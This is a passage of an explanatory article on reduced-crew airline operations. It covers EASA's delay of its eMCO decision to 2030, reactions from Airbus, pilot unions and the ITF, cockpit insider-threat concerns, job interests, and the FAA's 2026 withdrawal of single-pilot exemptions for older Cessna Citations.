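Assessing scenarios one at a time works somewhat against eMCO, because it shows where one pilot is worse than two but leaves out benefits elsewhere, such as a better-rested crew at landing. EASA's test concerns overall safety, so a large enough benefit at landing could in principle offset a small loss in cruise. Manufacturers who want to argue this would first have to show that the benefit exists.

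### What EASA decided

Before the final report appeared, EASA's January 2025 update moved the agency's decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop new cockpit technology and show, with data from normal two-pilot flights, that it makes flying safer before the agency considers flights with fewer pilots. This "Smart Cockpit" would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and address security threats. An eMCO rule would also have to cover fatigue management, help with decisions, and the psychological effects of working alone.

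It is sensible to test sleep detectors first on two-pilot flights. If a detector signals that one pilot is asleep, the other can check whether it is right, and a mistake does little harm. But a pilot may stay awake more easily with a colleague than alone, so these flights can't show how often a lone pilot would fall asleep.

AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that EASA had no timeline for changing the rules and did not foresee single-pilot operations in the next decade. "Rules out" is too strong for eMCO, because EASA's rulemaking task is still meant to produce a framework for introducing it safely. The target date for a decision is 2030, and the decision could be a refusal. According to ITF, eMCO was still only a proposal in December 2026, with support from some airlines.

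### How Airbus and the pilots responded

Airbus accepted the study's conclusions. It told AFM that flights would have "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", supported by appropriate automation, for the foreseeable future, and that pilots would remain central to operations. This doesn't commit Airbus to keeping two pilots at the controls, since an eMCO flight would also have a pilot in command. However, Dubois suggests in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without support from regulators, advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may remain research for years.

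Pilots' associations welcomed both the delay and the verdict. The president of ALPA, the largest North American pilots' union, credited the January delay to pressure from pilots around the world (ALPA, 2025). The European Cockpit Association called the study a "reality check" but warned that the motives for reducing crews remained. The association asks for new technology that complements a crew of two instead of replacing one of them (Aviationline, *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*).

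IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA quoted the study's verdict correctly in their paper to ICAO, but they also wrote that IFALPA, the pilots' federation, "concur" that the risks of eMCO exceed tolerable levels. Rutten and colleagues had found that nobody could show the risks to be acceptable, not that the risks were intolerable. Their finding is a good reason to refuse permission, but it does not measure the risks.

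The federations have a stronger case when they point to the lack of data on pilots who work alone for hours. They also raise a training problem that is easy to miss in a study of emergencies. New pilots learn much of the job by flying beside experienced ones, many of whom will soon retire. Under eMCO, a junior pilot would spend part of the cruise alone and another part asleep.

#### The locked door

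The federations' security argument covers unruly passengers, computer attacks and "insider threats", which come from people with authorised access to the aircraft. The most extreme insider threat is a pilot who wants to crash the aircraft. The reinforced cockpit door that keeps attackers out could also keep out anyone trying to stop that pilot. Under eMCO, one pilot would be alone behind the door for up to two and a half hours, on a schedule known in advance.

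Rutten and colleagues note that pilots are already alone when a colleague goes to the toilet, so the risk isn't new. But a toilet break lasts only minutes, and the colleague is awake and expects to return. Technology might help by preventing a pilot from flying the aircraft into the ground. However, a system that can overrule a pilot would be an attractive target for hackers, and it could overrule a pilot who was right.

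### Jobs and costs

Airlines and pilots' unions both have an interest in the outcome. Each pilot removed from a long flight would save the airline money and might put a union member out of work. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that pilots' unions were worried about job security as well as safety.

On its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, the transport workers' federation (ITF) openly presents smaller cockpit crews as the beginning of "automation-driven de-staffing" that would spread to cabins, ground crews and control towers. In October 2024 its member unions, which represent nearly 16.5 million workers, instructed it to oppose eMCO and any later reduction in crew. The instruction makes no exception for a system proven safe, so ITF would presumably oppose eMCO even if manufacturers met all of EASA's conditions.

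The European Cockpit Association calls the push for eMCO "commercially driven", and manufacturers stand to gain from selling an aircraft that needs fewer pilots. Airlines are divided. Aviación al Día's *european regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) reported that Cathay Pacific had discussed smaller crews with manufacturers, while Air France's chief executive said single-pilot flying was not a priority.

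These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. A lone pilot, for example, has no one to cross-check a decision, even if the person saying so is worried about jobs.

The subject became so sensitive that it limited what the researchers could do in public. Rouwhorst says that EASA asked them in September 2023 to stop promoting their website, and later decided that they should not speak at public events. They presented their final results at a closed online meeting of 28 people.

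### Why the United States stopped single-pilot flights in some small jets

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped allowing specially trained pilots to fly some older Cessna Citations alone. These small business jets are certified for two pilots, but the FAA had issued exemptions since 1984.

FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three main reasons:

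- **Broken conditions.** A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in an unsuitable device and falsified records of pilots' tests. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or could not extend it.
- **Weak oversight.** The exemptions belonged to training providers, which had no further involvement once a pilot had qualified. A pilot might not even know that an exemption had ended.
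- **Accidents.** Over 18 years, these Citations had about twice the accident rate, when flown by one pilot, of other Citations that are certified under the rules for smaller aircraft and were also flown by one pilot.

The FAA also cited two accidents in 2025. In May, a Citation crash killed six people aboard, and the FAA found that the pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. In December, another aircraft crashed while its pilot was flying without a qualified co-pilot. Investigators had not determined the cause of either accident when the FAA published its notice.

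FAA head Bryan Bedford later described the accident figures differently, saying in AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) that the accident record of single-pilot flights under the exemption was more than twice that of two-pilot flights. But both groups in the notice had one pilot, so its comparison can't measure the value of a second pilot. The notice also counts accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so the groups could differ partly because one flew more. Poor training could also explain some of the difference.

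Business aviation groups asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). They then requested a 90-day delay and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). In October Bedford agreed to keep talking and showed interest in approving modified aircraft for single-pilot flying.

The accident figures are weak evidence about eMCO, because the Citation pilots flew alone from take-off to landing, often without an airline supervising them, and had no colleague to wake. The FAA distinguishes these exemptions from those it grants to airlines, which remain responsible for their pilots.

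When the FAA permitted single-pilot Citation flights in 1984, it reasoned that no data specifically showed them to be less safe than two-pilot flights, and it expected them to provide more data. Forty years later, it began an in-depth review of whether people were following the conditions. EASA, by contrast, will not allow eMCO until an applicant shows that it is as safe as flying with two pilots. Even then, EASA would have to keep checking that crews followed the conditions, since captains in the A350 study often broke the waiting rule even with researchers watching.
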